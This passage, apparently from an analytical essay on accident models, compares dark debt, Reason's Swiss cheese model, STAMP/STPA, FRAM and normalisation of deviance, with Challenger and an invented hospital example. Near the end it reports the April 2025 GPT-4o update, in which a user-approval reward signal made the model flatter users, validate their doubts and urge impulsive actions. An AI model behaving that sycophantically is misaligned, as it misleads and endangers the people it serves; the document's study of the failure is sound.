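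An organisation that cannot target a particular vulnerability can still prepare people to deal with whatever appears. The STELLA report recommends adaptive capacity as a general measure, not as a cure for dark debt in particular. Adaptive capacity is the ability of people and their organisation to adjust to events they did not plan for. For example, the Travis CI team had arranged its other way of making changes beforehand. When the automated tools confused them, the engineers went back to simple typed commands and searched the raw logs. They quickly formed and abandoned one explanation after another. Experts who stay in regular contact with the system can join such a search sooner than those who do not.

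Postmortems, the reviews engineers hold after an anomaly, are the main way to update their mental models of the system. One workshop participant thought that colleagues' skill lay more in revising their models efficiently than in having good ones. But the companies did not always make much use of postmortems. Most dealt with a single event in isolation, and few people consulted old ones.

Adaptive capacity usually depends on people noticing that something is wrong, which is easy to overlook in these cases. In all three, the system slowed down or stopped responding, so the engineers knew there was a problem and had time to act. In the invented hospital, the program produces its list on schedule, and the first sign of trouble may be a blood clot in a patient who went home a week ago. Staff could still adapt, perhaps by telephoning patients the day after they go home, but somebody would have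 to decide to do that before anything seemed wrong.

### Is dark debt more than a name?

The report covers only three anomalies, which the companies selected. Engineers handled all three successfully, which suits a study of how engineers cope but may make coping seem more effective than it is. SNAFUcatchers intended the cases as a starting point for discussion, and they serve that purpose well. They show that capable engineers can fail to recognise harmful interactions, but not how often this happens or what share of all outages it causes.

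The report also lists ten outages from 2012 to 2016 with what it calls the dark debt signature, including one at the trading firm Knight Capital and several at airlines. It asserts that nobody had appreciated the mechanisms beforehand, but it gives only names and dates, so readers have to check each case elsewhere.

The metaphor also has problems. Unlike someone who creates dark debt, a borrower knows about the loan, receives something for it and can ask how much is still owed. Fowler had the same difficulty in 2009, when he could not think of a financial parallel for debt that a careful team takes on without realising it. Companies arguably do gain something, because the features they add bring the complexity that produces dark debt. But the word still leads managers to expect a figure and a repayment plan. SNAFUcatchers adopted the metaphor despite warning that the original had already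 misled people in this way. Vanessa Yiu of Goldman Sachs has since given a talk that treats dark debt as a form of technical debt and offers strategies to prevent and mitigate it, which is hard to reconcile with the report's claim that no specific countermeasure exists.

A more serious worry is that the central claim may be true by definition. If dark debt is whatever stays invisible until an anomaly reveals it, then a vulnerability that a reviewer finds before any anomaly was never dark debt, and finding such vulnerabilities could not count against the claim. The report's notion of "fundamental surprise", a surprise that overturns basic beliefs about how a system works, has the same weakness. Colyer writes that people cannot anticipate one "by definition", because they have no model from which to infer the outcome.

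The report says the vulnerability was "not recognized or recognizable" before the anomaly, which combines two claims. Investigators can check the first, that nobody had recognized it, by reading old messages and interviewing the engineers, and it seems to be true of the three workshop cases. The cases are less convincing support for the second, that nobody could have recognized it. Chef's default was a setting that anyone with access could have read. An engineer might have discovered the Logstash danger in a few minutes by stalling Logstash on a test system with snoopy installed and then typing a command. Both checks are easier to propose, and look easier to do, in hindsight. Still, the distinction matters because a problem that nobody thought to look for calls for different remedies from one that nobody could have seen.

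SNAFUcatchers anticipated the objection that good design, code review and thorough testing would prevent dark debt. They replied that engineers had already used these and many other methods on the systems that failed. This is a fair answer to anyone who believes such methods are sufficient. It does not show that they are useless, because the vulnerabilities that review and testing removed never caused outages and so were never discussed at the workshop. The reply also leaves open whether tests directed at interactions would have done better.

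### What dark debt adds to Reason's account

Reason and Cook had already described much of the idea. SNAFUcatchers wrote that the anomalies arose from several latent factors, which minor events then activated. Because combinations of weaknesses are unpredictable, Reason proposed looking for the weaknesses separately.

That answer works when each weakness is recognizable on its own. A command recorder that satisfies the auditors doesn't look like a weakness, and neither does a log collector on another machine. An inspector who asked about them would hear sensible reasons for both. Dark debt is a useful name for cases like this, where the parts look sound and the vulnerability exists only in the connection between them. Inspection findings also go out of date much faster in software. Reason's inspectors visited ships and power stations, where a finding might stay true for months. If engineers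 change a system twenty times a day, a finding may be out of date by the evening.

The STELLA account is weaker than Reason's on organisational causes. According to the report, postmortems at the three companies concentrated on technical details and rarely examined staffing, management or pressure to deliver. Reason would have wanted to know why Chef had that default and whether anyone had time to question it. The workshop cases lack the information to answer such questions, so ordinary management decisions may have contributed to some failures that look like pure interaction between components.

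Woods' theorem helps with a difficulty that Reason left open when he made detection depend on adequate access and system knowledge. At the invented hospital, the two facts that together reveal the danger of the fifty-entry limit may belong to different departments, so neither has reason to worry. As the hospital adds programs, it becomes less likely that any one person will know both facts. The two departments could see the danger if they shared what they knew, but someone would need a reason to bring them together.

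## STAMP and FRAM, which explain accidents without hidden faults

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the psychologist Erik Hollnagel both hold that an accident can happen even when nothing in the system is broken. Leveson devised a procedure that would give the two departments at the invented hospital the reason they need to compare what they know. An analyst starts from an outcome that must never happen, such as a patient going home without a drug she needs, then works out who or what is supposed to prevent it and what information they have. Hollnagel starts instead from the adjustments people make every day to get their work done.

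### Accidents in which every part worked

In September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in a crosswind on a wet runway. Its thrust reversers, which direct the engines' thrust forwards to slow the aircraft, are dangerous in flight, so software blocks them until it detects signs of a landing. According to slides on the crash by Thomas (2018), a colleague of Leveson's, each main landing gear strut had to carry 6.3 tons and the wheels had to turn at 72 knots or more. The aircraft touched down on one side first, and its wheels skimmed over the water. The wheel brakes began working after four seconds and the reversers opened after nine, when the aircraft was 1,525 metres down the 2,800-metre runway. It ran off the runway, killing two people and seriously injuring 51. The software had worked as its designers intended. Airbus later lowered the weight threshold to 2 tons.

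The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes several more accidents of this kind. When the Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs, their sensors falsely signalled a landing. The engineers expected this noise, but nobody had put it in the software requirements, and the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the ground. In a less serious case, a car rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with a device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The device worked well against thieves, but it also disabled every one of the company's cars that travelled on the local ferries.

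Whether these accidents had a hidden fault depends on what counts as a fault. Reason could reasonably have called the 6.3-ton threshold a latent condition, since designers created it and it did no harm until it combined with crosswind and water. Avižienis and colleagues might have classed it as a deliberate fault without malice. The disagreement with Reason is therefore partly about words, but it also matters in practice, because an inspector who compared each part of the Warsaw aircraft with its specification would have found nothing wrong.

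### Safety as a control problem

In STAMP, Leveson's model, safety depends on controlling how a system behaves. A controller is any person, program or organisation that directs a process towards a goal. It issues control actions and receives feedback about their effects. It chooses each action using a process model, which is its working picture of the process. A safety constraint is a condition that the system must always meet, such as aircraft staying a minimum distance apart. Accidents happen when the controllers do not enforce such a constraint. At Warsaw, the software's process model wrongly represented the aircraft as still flying.

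Leveson and Thomas illustrate the importance of feedback with a flight simulator at the University of Graz. Its rudder pedals kept breaking, although identical pedals in the real aircraft did not. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it comes to a stop, but the simulator did not reproduce this movement, so pilots braked harder and longer than they needed to. The best remedy was to add the movement to the software, although the university could also have bought stronger pedals or retrained the pilots.

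The process model resembles the mental model in the STELLA report, but Leveson applies the idea to machines as well as people. An analyst can therefore ask the same questions about the hospital's pharmacist and its retrieval program.

### STPA applied to the discharge list

STPA is the method that Leveson built on STAMP for finding hazards in advance. It has four steps.

The analyst begins with the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. At the hospital, the loss is a patient's injury or death. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will cause a loss in the worst circumstances, such as a patient going home with a list that omits a drug she should be taking. "The retrieval program drops early entries" is a possible cause of that hazard, not a hazard itself. The analyst then reverses the hazard to get a safety constraint: no patient may go home with a list that omits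 a drug she should be taking.

The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who directs what and what feedback they receive. Doctors pause and restart drugs, the pharmacist approves lists, and managers decide how long a review may take. The pharmacist's feedback about the patient comes from the entries on her screen. Leveson and Thomas advise checking the diagram for gaps in responsibility. Here, any doctor can pause a drug, but the hospital has not made anyone responsible for ending the pause.

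The analyst then considers how each control action could be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four kinds of unsafe control action, and the table shows them for two decisions at the hospital.

| Kind of unsafe control action | Doctor pauses the blood thinner | Pharmacist approves the list |
|---|---|---|
| Not providing the action | The doctor leaves the patient on the drug before an operation that requires a pause | The pharmacist approves no list, and the patient goes home without one |
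| Providing the action | The doctor pauses the drug for a patient who is too likely to form a clot without it | The pharmacist approves a list that lacks a drug the patient should restart |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The doctor pauses the drug only an hour before the operation | The pharmacist approves the list before the doctor has finished changing the prescriptions |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The pause continues after the patient should have restarted the drug | Does not apply, because an approval has no duration |

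In the final step, the analyst explains how each unsafe action could come about. The pharmacist might approve a list without the blood thinner because she believes her screen shows the patient's whole file. For most patients it does, but for a patient with ninety entries, forty are missing and nothing indicates this. Leveson and Thomas warn of sensors that give correct but misleading information, such as a wheel speed of zero when the wheels have locked on a moving aircraft. The retrieval program is this kind of sensor. The pause could last too long because the instruction to end it is a sentence in the file, and the doctor who wrote it may be off duty when the patient leaves.

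The analyst can turn these two scenarios into safety requirements:

1. The software must show the pharmacist how many entries are missing from her screen, and must not accept her approval until she has opened them.
2. When a doctor pauses a drug, the hospital must name a clinician who will decide whether the patient restarts it, and must not release the discharge list until that decision is on record.

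Neither requirement mentions the limit of fifty, and both would still be useful if an engineer changed it. The rule about paused drugs would protect patients even if the retrieval program failed in some new way. But the hospital would have to keep its record of pauses separate from the text the program fetches, or the new safeguard would have the same weakness as the old system.

The example makes STPA look more effective than it is, because anyone who already knows about the missing blood thinner knows where to look. Without that knowledge, the result would depend on the diagram. An analyst who drew a single arrow from "patient's file" to "pharmacist", and never asked what lay between them, could complete all four steps without discovering the retrieval limit. The analyst also has to think of the circumstances in which an action is unsafe, and no table can guarantee that, even if the four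 kinds of unsafe control action are "provably complete", as Leveson and Thomas say.

Analysts using STPA also deliberately disregard probability, assuming the worst case and keeping an unsafe action on the list even if a safeguard exists. Leveson and Thomas have some reason to distrust probabilities. One manufacturer of lithium-ion aircraft batteries calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but in 2013 two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. Still, a hospital with a long list of scenarios has to decide which to address first. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking them by the losses they could cause, which doesn't help much when nearly every scenario ends in harm to a patient. The safety officer had the same difficulty with Reason's approach.

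### FRAM and everyday variability

Hollnagel's FRAM, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, describes work as a set of functions, which are things that people or machines do, such as reviewing a list. Each function has six aspects.

| Aspect | Meaning | In the pharmacist's review |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function, or what it works on | The draft list |
| Output | What the function produces | The approved list |
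| Precondition | What must be true before it can begin | The interaction check has finished |
| Resource | What it needs or uses up | The pharmacist's attention and the entries on her screen |
| Control | What guides or regulates it | The hospital's review procedure |
| Time | Deadlines and other limits of time | The ward needs the bed by noon |

The analyst connects the functions in a network, where the output of one function becomes the input, the precondition or some other aspect of another. The analyst then asks how each output varies in ordinary work, especially in timing and precision. Hollnagel argues that people constantly adjust what they do to the time and resources available, and that the same adjustments produce both good results and accidents. Most variations fade or cancel out, but occasionally several reinforce one another. He calls this functional resonance, after the way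 small, well-timed pushes make a swing go higher.

Suppose the hospital's pharmacist usually phones the ward about any patient who has stayed longer than two weeks. No procedure requires the call, but she has found long files confusing. One morning she receives twice as many lists as usual, the patient's transport arrives early, and the draft looks tidy, so she skips the call. The patient's frequent blood tests have also added enough entries to push the doctor's note out of the latest fifty. Each of these variations is normal on a ward, but together they result in the patient going home without her blood thinner.

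An analyst using STPA could easily overlook the telephone call, because it is nobody's official responsibility. FRAM is stronger here, because an analyst who asked the pharmacist how she really worked would probably hear about the call. It is an unofficial layer of defence, and managers who shorten the review might remove it without knowing it exists.

FRAM leads less directly to a requirement, however. The hospital could make the call compulsory, spread discharges over the day, or add staff on busy mornings. The network of functions does not show which of these would prevent the most harm, or how much variation is too much. Resonance is only a metaphor, and after any accident an investigator can find some ordinary variations that coincided. An investigator using STAMP can likewise describe any accident as inadequate control. Reason conceded that no experiment could refute the Swiss cheese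 model, and the same is true of STAMP and FRAM.

### Is Swiss cheese a row of dominoes?

Leveson claims that Reason "reinvented the domino model" with slices of cheese. H. W. Heinrich published the domino model in 1931. It describes an accident as a row of five dominoes, from "social environment and ancestry" to injury, in which the fall of the first knocks down the rest. Leveson and Thomas also call dominoes and cheese slices "essentially equivalent".

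Hopkins (2023) replied in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, an essay for a volume in Reason's honour. He is plainly partisan, but his main argument, which depends on the difference between sufficient and necessary causes, is good. A sufficient cause is enough to produce the outcome if nothing else changes, as the push on the first domino is enough to topple the last. The outcome would not have occurred without a necessary cause. Each failed barrier in Reason's model is necessary, but none is sufficient alone. If a hospital's interaction check misses a dangerous pair of drugs, this does not make the pharmacist miss it too, and Reason expects her to catch it.

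Hopkins is therefore right that Reason's model is not a row of dominoes, but investigators who use his own test for a cause may overlook hidden faults that duplicate each other. Suppose the hospital's prompt also included an instruction to leave out any drug that a doctor had paused. The retrieval limit and the prompt would then each be enough to remove the blood thinner from the draft, so correcting only one would make no difference. By Hopkins's test neither would count as a cause, although both need correcting.

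Hopkins also rejects four other criticisms by Leveson. Three are that Reason's model assumes a single root cause, emphasises human error, and overlooks weaknesses that arose years earlier. These don't fit the account of latent conditions in Reason's 1997 book. The fourth is that Reason discounts systemic factors. Hopkins replies that "organisational factors are systemic factors", but this does not fully answer Leveson. A model can include organisational factors without showing how they interact with other factors, and she is mainly interested in those interactions.

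Hopkins also concedes in a footnote that barriers often depend on one another, and that the collapse of one sometimes brings down all the rest, but he says this "is not the fault of the model". This reply defends Reason's theory better than it defends the 2000 picture.

Hollnagel's criticism is milder. As Larouzee and Le Coze explain, he divides accident models into three families. Simple linear models describe a series of events, complex linear models add latent conditions that combine with unsafe acts, and systemic models allow causes and effects to influence each other. He puts Reason's model in the complex linear family. Larouzee and Le Coze object that Reason considered the whole system, including its senior managers. He did, but that does not answer Hollnagel's point about mutual influence.

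In the invented hospital, managers shortened the pharmacist's review because the drafts had been good. A shorter review finds fewer mistakes, so the drafts appear even better, which gives managers a reason to shorten it again. This loop can weaken a defence for years without anyone making an obvious error. A STAMP control structure can easily show the loop, but a row of slices cannot. Hollnagel's label is fair to Reason's 2000 picture but less fair to his 1995 version, which included feedback.

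"Linear" has become something of a catch-all criticism in this field. *Safety III* (Leveson, 2020) groups FRAM with the domino and Swiss cheese models, under the linear chain of failure events. That seems unfair to Hollnagel, because the functions in FRAM form a network.

Sidney Dekker, another safety researcher, attacks Reason on more philosophical grounds. He regards Swiss cheese as a product of the worldview of Newton and Descartes, and Hopkins takes up three of his arguments:

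- Dekker claims that Newton's third law, by which every action has an equal and opposite reaction, leads people to expect large causes behind large accidents. Hopkins replies that the law is about forces. A finger on a trigger can kill someone without contradicting Newton. He is clearly right.
- Dekker argues that the past does not fully determine the future, so investigating past accidents has limited value. Hopkins answers that an investigator does not have to predict anything, but only has to find conditions whose removal would have prevented the accident. This is a good reply about one accident. It is weaker as a guide to the next one, which may need a different combination.
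- Dekker holds that the split between mind and matter leaves "human error" as a final explanation whenever no machine has failed. Hopkins points out that Reason's model directs investigators to the causes of errors, such as a badly lit dial. On this point, too, Hopkins is right.

Hopkins is less persuasive about hindsight. He accepts that it distorts judgements of blame, but calls it a virtue when the aim is prevention. Yet an investigator who knows about the missing blood thinner will concentrate on the retrieval limit and may pass over an outdated interaction table that endangers more people. Hopkins also does not discuss Dekker's 2006 warning that people who see a system as separate layers may check the quality of each layer and neglect how the layers work together. The workshop anomalies in the STELLA report are good evidence for this warning.

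### What happened when researchers compared the methods

Underwood and Waterson (2013), in *Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis*, tested the rival models on a train derailment. On 23 February 2007 an express train came off the rails at a set of points near Grayrigg in Cumbria, northern England. One passenger died and 30 people were seriously injured. The bars that held the movable rails in position had failed one after another. Staff had found and renewed a failed joint on 7 January, but it failed again. Five routine inspections between 14 January and 11 February reported no defects. On 18 February a manager who had volunteered to do the next inspection forgot to check the points, and the maintenance records wrongly showed the inspection as complete.

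Underwood and Waterson analysed the official accident report with three methods: the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's version of the Swiss cheese model, STAMP, and AcciMap, which the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen developed to chart decisions at each level of an organisation. Underwood did the Swiss cheese and STAMP analyses, Waterson did the AcciMap analysis, and each then reviewed the other's work.

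All three methods covered the accident broadly, from the loose fastenings up to Network Rail, the company that managed the track. STAMP showed most clearly who controlled what and which feedback was missing. For example, the signalling system could not detect that the points had failed. The charts from the other two methods did not show how missing feedback affected Network Rail's managers. But STAMP took about twice as long, and its results filled several documents instead of a single chart. Underwood and Waterson concluded that the Swiss cheese model is still viable and that the newer methods evolved from it.

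This is useful evidence about how well the methods organise known facts, but much weaker evidence about how well they find hidden faults, because all three analyses relied on a report by investigators who had already found the faults. The Bureau's method is also a much improved version of Swiss cheese, with a chart based on AcciMap, so its success is little evidence for the basic Swiss cheese model. Only one person applied each method, to a single accident, and the two researchers judged the results themselves.

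Leveson and Thomas make stronger claims for STPA, which they compare with fault tree analysis and failure mode analysis. In fault tree analysis, an analyst works backwards from an unwanted event to the failures that could cause it. In failure mode analysis, the analyst asks how each component might fail. Leveson and Thomas say that in all the evaluations, STPA found every scenario that the older methods found and many more, often involving software. They also say that only STPA identified the causes of some accidents that the analysts did not know had happened, and that it took much less time and money.

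The claim about unknown accidents is the most impressive because it concerns foresight, and it makes sense in the hospital example. An analyst listing ways the retrieval program could fail might think of crashes and mixed-up patients, but might not list fetching exactly fifty entries, because the program is supposed to do that. But Leveson invented STPA, and the handbook refers readers to workshop presentations instead of giving the evaluations' designs and numbers. Finding more scenarios is also an ambiguous result, since some may be trivial. Underwood and Waterson cite a 2011 study by Belmonte and colleagues that compared FRAM with fault trees in railway traffic supervision. They read this and similar studies as evidence that the newer methods give a deeper understanding of complex behaviour, which is not quite the same as finding more of the faults that matter.

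STPA has also reached software companies. Klein and colleagues at Google held a workshop on it, which suggests that the method appeals to experienced engineers. To show that it works better than ordinary design reviews, they would need to compare how many later outages each predicted.

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies STAMP to AI systems. One of its cases is a Tesla crash near Williston, Florida, in May 2016. The car was driving on Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, when a lorry crossed the road ahead. The car did not brake, and its driver died. US investigators found that the vision system was not designed to identify a crossing lorry and could not do so, and that the car let its driver stop paying attention for long periods. Dobbe derives two constraints from the case. The car must prevent prolonged inattention, and the company must either enable the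 system to detect crossing lorries or restrict it to places where missing one would not be dangerous. The crash resembles the Warsaw accident because the vision system worked as designed. But Dobbe worked from a finished investigation, so the case does not show that anyone using STAMP would have identified the danger before the crash.

### Labour, skill and results

Learning these methods takes time. In *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, Thomas (2024) tells beginners that they need training and practice with a qualified instructor. An analysis also needs people who know how the work is really done, which at the hospital would mean taking doctors, pharmacists and programmers away from their jobs. Leveson and Thomas's claim that STPA is cheap may be true compared with building a full set of fault trees, but a hospital that has never done a formal hazard analysis would be comparing it with doing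 nothing.

The results also depend on the analyst. Underwood and Waterson rated STAMP's reliability as moderate, but that was their own judgement, not a measurement of whether two analysts would agree. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a more formal way of writing scenarios, partly to help new practitioners who get stuck and to help reviewers find gaps. Both aims suggest that people using the original method have sometimes stopped too early.

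The evidence is weakest on whether these methods prevent accidents. Underwood and Waterson compared charts, and Leveson and Thomas report how many scenarios analysts found. Neither shows that organisations using STAMP or FRAM go on to have fewer accidents. An added requirement can also become less effective as people get used to it. At the hospital, a clinician would have to record a decision about every paused drug, but after some months of routine cases, busy staff might confirm the decision by habit, much as Eastern's mechanics initialled a step that someone else had always done for them.

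## The view that the faults were known and not acted on

Eastern Air Lines already had eight incidents on file before its L-1011 lost oil pressure, so a better method of analysis might not have helped it much. On the fourth position, organisations usually know about the faults beforehand, although the knowledge may be scattered among several people, and people often blame complexity afterwards. If that is right, such an organisation gains little from searching for more faults, because its problem is how it treats the warnings it already has.

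### Turner's incubation period

The sociologist Barry Turner developed an early version of this position from British public inquiries. He examined three of them in *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976) and extended the work in his 1978 book *Man-Made Disasters*. The retrospective *Barry Turner* describes the stages of a disaster in his model. At first, people share beliefs about hazards and take precautions that match. During the incubation period that follows, events that contradict those beliefs accumulate, often for years, while people fail to notice or understand them. A precipitating event, much like Reason's trigger, then reveals that the beliefs were wrong, and the disaster follows. Rescuers improvise, and eventually people revise their beliefs.

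Turner gave four reasons why the events of the incubation period go unrecognised. The examples here are from the invented hospital:

- People hold rigid beliefs, dismiss complaints from outsiders, or concentrate on a "decoy" problem that hides a bigger one. Staff might be so busy correcting misspelt drug names that they brush off a daughter who says a drug is missing.
- Information is scattered or buried in noise. One department knows the limit of fifty and another knows what the pharmacist's screen shows.
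- Precautions are out of date, so nobody remarks when people break them. The review procedure might still describe paper files.
- People are reluctant to fear the worst and play down a danger as it grows.

Turner's work gives much more support to the claim that knowledge of a hazard is scattered across an organisation than to the claim that the organisation knows and doesn't care. If people recognised a warning but responded badly, he was inclined to call the result an accident rather than a disaster. He also warned against judging decision-makers too harshly with hindsight. But he added that powerful groups can decide which hazards count, so a hospital may never treat a nurse's worry as a known hazard.

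### Who knew about Challenger's O-rings

Each of the space shuttle's two solid rocket boosters was built from steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, the second as a backup. Morton Thiokol built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center supervised the work. On 28 January 1986 a joint leaked hot gas and Challenger broke up, killing its crew of seven. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed the history of the seals. Neither NASA nor Thiokol had originally expected hot gas to touch the rings.

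| Date | What engineers found | How NASA and Thiokol responded |
|---|---|---|
| 1977–79 | Under pressure, the joint opened when it should have closed. Marshall engineers warned of "catastrophic failure" | Thiokol saw no significant problem. The Commission found no reply to the engineers' memos |
| November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a first ring on the second flight | Marshall did not enter the damage in its problem-tracking system |
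| 1982 | New tests persuaded Marshall's managers that the second ring might not seal once the joint had opened | NASA reclassified the joint as lacking a full backup, then waived the rule that required one |
| February 1984 | Gas damaged first rings in two joints on one flight | Thiokol calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches and showed that a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed |
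| January 1985 | On the coldest launch so far, at 53°F, soot got past first rings and heat reached a second ring | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but is acceptable" |
| June 1985 | A first ring from an April flight had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inches | Marshall's project manager imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for every later flight |

The last ring had lost nearly twice the supposed maximum. The project manager, Lawrence Mulloy, explained that the calculation assumed that the first ring in a joint sealed. This one, in a nozzle joint, had not sealed, and he thought the pressure in the leak test had been too low to reveal the fault. Marshall had already begun to test at a higher pressure. But the test air blew holes in the protective putty, through which jets of hot gas could reach the rings. Nozzle rings had problems on 12% of flights at the lowest test pressure,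 56% at the next and 88% at the highest. Thiokol and NASA knew about this effect and accepted it because they wanted to be sure that the rings sealed.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *System Effects*, explains how sensible people could keep flying the shuttle despite known faults. In a process she calls the normalisation of deviance, a group repeatedly reinterprets departures from expected performance as acceptable, until they seem normal. The warning signs were mixed, because a flight with damage might be followed by one without any, which suggested that the latest repair had worked. Some signs were weak. The cold of January 1985 seemed exceptional, and Thiokol described it as the worst temperature change in Florida's history. Other signs became routine, and every safe return added to the confidence. Every mission also had anomalies in many parts of the shuttle. NASA's managers were not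 simply indifferent, since NASA did stop flying when it found a plain danger, such as a cracked fuel duct.

Vaughan and the Commission differ over who knew. Vaughan writes that everyone at NASA knew about the problem and its history. The Commission found that the officials who decided to launch were unaware of the recent trouble with the rings, of Thiokol's first written advice not to launch below 53°F, and of its engineers' continuing opposition after their managers had reversed that advice. The chief astronaut called the rings "the secret seal". The records suggest that senior reviewers knew part of the story. At NASA's top-level review before a flight in 1984, they were told about the erosion and the reasons for accepting it. In February 1985 the same level of review included only one reference to the problem, which was reassuring and did not mention cold. Vaughan calls this structural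 secrecy, which can occur without anyone concealing anything. Senior reviewers depended on the project's own engineers for information, so each level of review built on the conclusions of the level below.

They also differ over blame. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the Commission held that managers knew or should have known of the hazard and failed to prevent a predictable accident. Vaughan found no deliberate gamble with lives and, according to Psych Safety's summary of her 1996 book, no broken rules. The finding that no rules were broken seems too generous, because NASA's procedures required Marshall to report a launch constraint to the next level of management, and apparently that level never heard of this one. But a breach of a reporting rule doesn't show that anyone expected to lose the shuttle.

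The night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers objected to the cold. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that they did not have enough data to persuade NASA's managers. But they had more data than they compiled. In a 1985 bench test, a ring at 50°F had still not regained contact with the metal after ten minutes, and Challenger's joints were at 31°F at launch. The Commission printed two graphs of earlier flights by temperature, one with only the damaged flights and one with all of them. The first shows seven flights with damage in the joints between segments, at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F, with no apparent pattern. The second shows that all four flights below 65°F had damage, as did only three of the 19 warmer flights whose boosters NASA recovered. The higher test pressure is not enough to explain this, because among the 15 flights after Marshall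 raised it for these joints, all four cold flights had damage but only two of the 11 warmer ones did.

### The case that most disasters follow known hazards

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, make the boldest version of the argument and apply it to AI. (AUC, the area under the curve, is a common score for how well a model sorts cases.) They write that, on closer examination, people knew the hazards well before disasters happened, and social, political and economic pressures kept organisations from acting. They call it a misconception that disasters are freak results of unforeseeable interactions. They name six organisational causes and expect all six to operate in AI companies.

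| Cause | Earlier example | How it appears in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Poor perception of risk | NASA lost sight of the temperatures at which the shuttle was safe | Companies treat benchmark scores as evidence of safety |
| Incentives | Boeing suppressed safety work on a new subsystem of the 737 MAX | Companies reward releases, and safety reviewers have no veto |
| Permanent rush | The US Navy lost the submarine Scorpion after cutting short its overhaul | Companies talk of an "AI race" and ship test versions as infrastructure |
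| No bad news | Silicon Valley Bank changed its risk model after an unwelcome stress test | Companies sideline research on harms or send it through lawyers |
| Safe parts in an unsafe system | Chernobyl's operators insisted that they had followed procedures | Companies leave safety to filters and guard models |
| Passing on responsibility | Prosecutors charged the safety driver after an Uber automated car killed a cyclist | Companies rely on a human check and disclaim later harm |

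The bank is Kroll and colleagues' best example. Its risk staff found that rising interest rates would reduce the value of its bonds, but the bank changed the assumptions that produced this result. About two and a half years later, rising rates brought it down. Other examples fit the thesis poorly. A health-care model used past spending to estimate how ill patients were, and so underestimated the needs of Black patients, on whom the health-care system had spent less. Its developers were worried about bias but, by Kroll and colleagues' own account, did not realise that using spending would introduce it. Another cause the paper lists, that safe parts can form an unsafe system, is close to Leveson's position and can apply even when nobody has ignored a warning. The paper makes a reasonable case that the same organisational problems recur, but it doesn't count how many disasters followed known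 hazards, and its column on AI consists mostly of observations about the industry.

Kroll and colleagues are more convincing on what to do with a warning. They argue that an organisation has to agree beforehand that certain concerns will be decisive, because permission to raise them is not enough. Some large internet companies do this for reliability. They set a limit on failures, and once a service exceeds it, the team delays new features. Managers can override the limit, but they have to give something up to do so.

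### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had no such agreement about its testers' impressions in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honest or sensible answers. It flattered them and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

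OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May 2025. Late in training, the model writes answers, several reward signals rate them, and the company adjusts the model to make highly rated answers more likely. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

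Before the release, the evidence was as follows:

- Offline evaluations, which run the model on prepared sets of questions, generally looked good.
- In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users, people seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style.
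- No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed that risk in GPT-4o for some time.

OpenAI considered holding the update back based only on what the testers said, but decided to launch because users had responded well. It completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. It later described the launch as "the wrong call".

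The A/B test was a weaker safeguard than it looked, because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the new reward signal had trained the model to produce responses that win the same kind of approval. A model trained to please people too much would therefore tend to score well because of that fault. This is close to a common-cause failure, since one bias could affect both the training and the test. The testers' impressions were at least partly independent of that bias.

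Even so, "slightly off" is weak evidence that OpenAI knew about the fault. The company knew that sycophancy was a general risk, and it had a vague sign that something was wrong with this version, but by its own account nobody connected the two. The account is unusually detailed, and the programmer Simon Willison (2025) likened it to a good outage postmortem. But OpenAI wrote it after the fact, and it leaves out how many testers had doubts and how often they had said the same about updates that turned out fine. OpenAI has since promised to block launches on qualitative signals even when A/B results look good. Kroll and colleagues recommend this kind of advance commitment, but without a count of past false alarms, outsiders can't tell how often this will block good updates.

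### What would show that a warning went unheeded

A problem for this whole position is that it doesn't count the warnings in systems that didn't fail. Perrow, quoted in *Barry Turner*, pointed out that inquiries examine only systems that failed, and not similar ones that didn't. An investigator who knows the outcome can search the files for the memo that predicted it. Hindsight bias makes that memo stand out, and schemes for reporting near misses would put more warnings in the files.

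Suppose staff at the invented hospital raise 400 concerns a year, two of them about faults that would seriously harm a patient. A good manager recognises 90% of the serious concerns and mistakes 10% of the harmless ones for serious. She acts on about 42 concerns a year, of which about 40 are harmless. If she becomes a little more sceptical and then misses the concern about early notes, an investigator who reads only that message will probably call her negligent.

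This defence is weaker for Challenger. The warnings there were about one joint, they continued for eight years, and the damage grew. To tell an unheeded fault from an invisible one, an investigator would need four things on record:

1. A warning, dated before the event, that describes how the fault would cause harm.
2. Evidence of who received it and whether they could have stopped the work.
3. The reason for going ahead, and what result would have changed the decision.
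4. The other warnings from the same period, including those that came to nothing.

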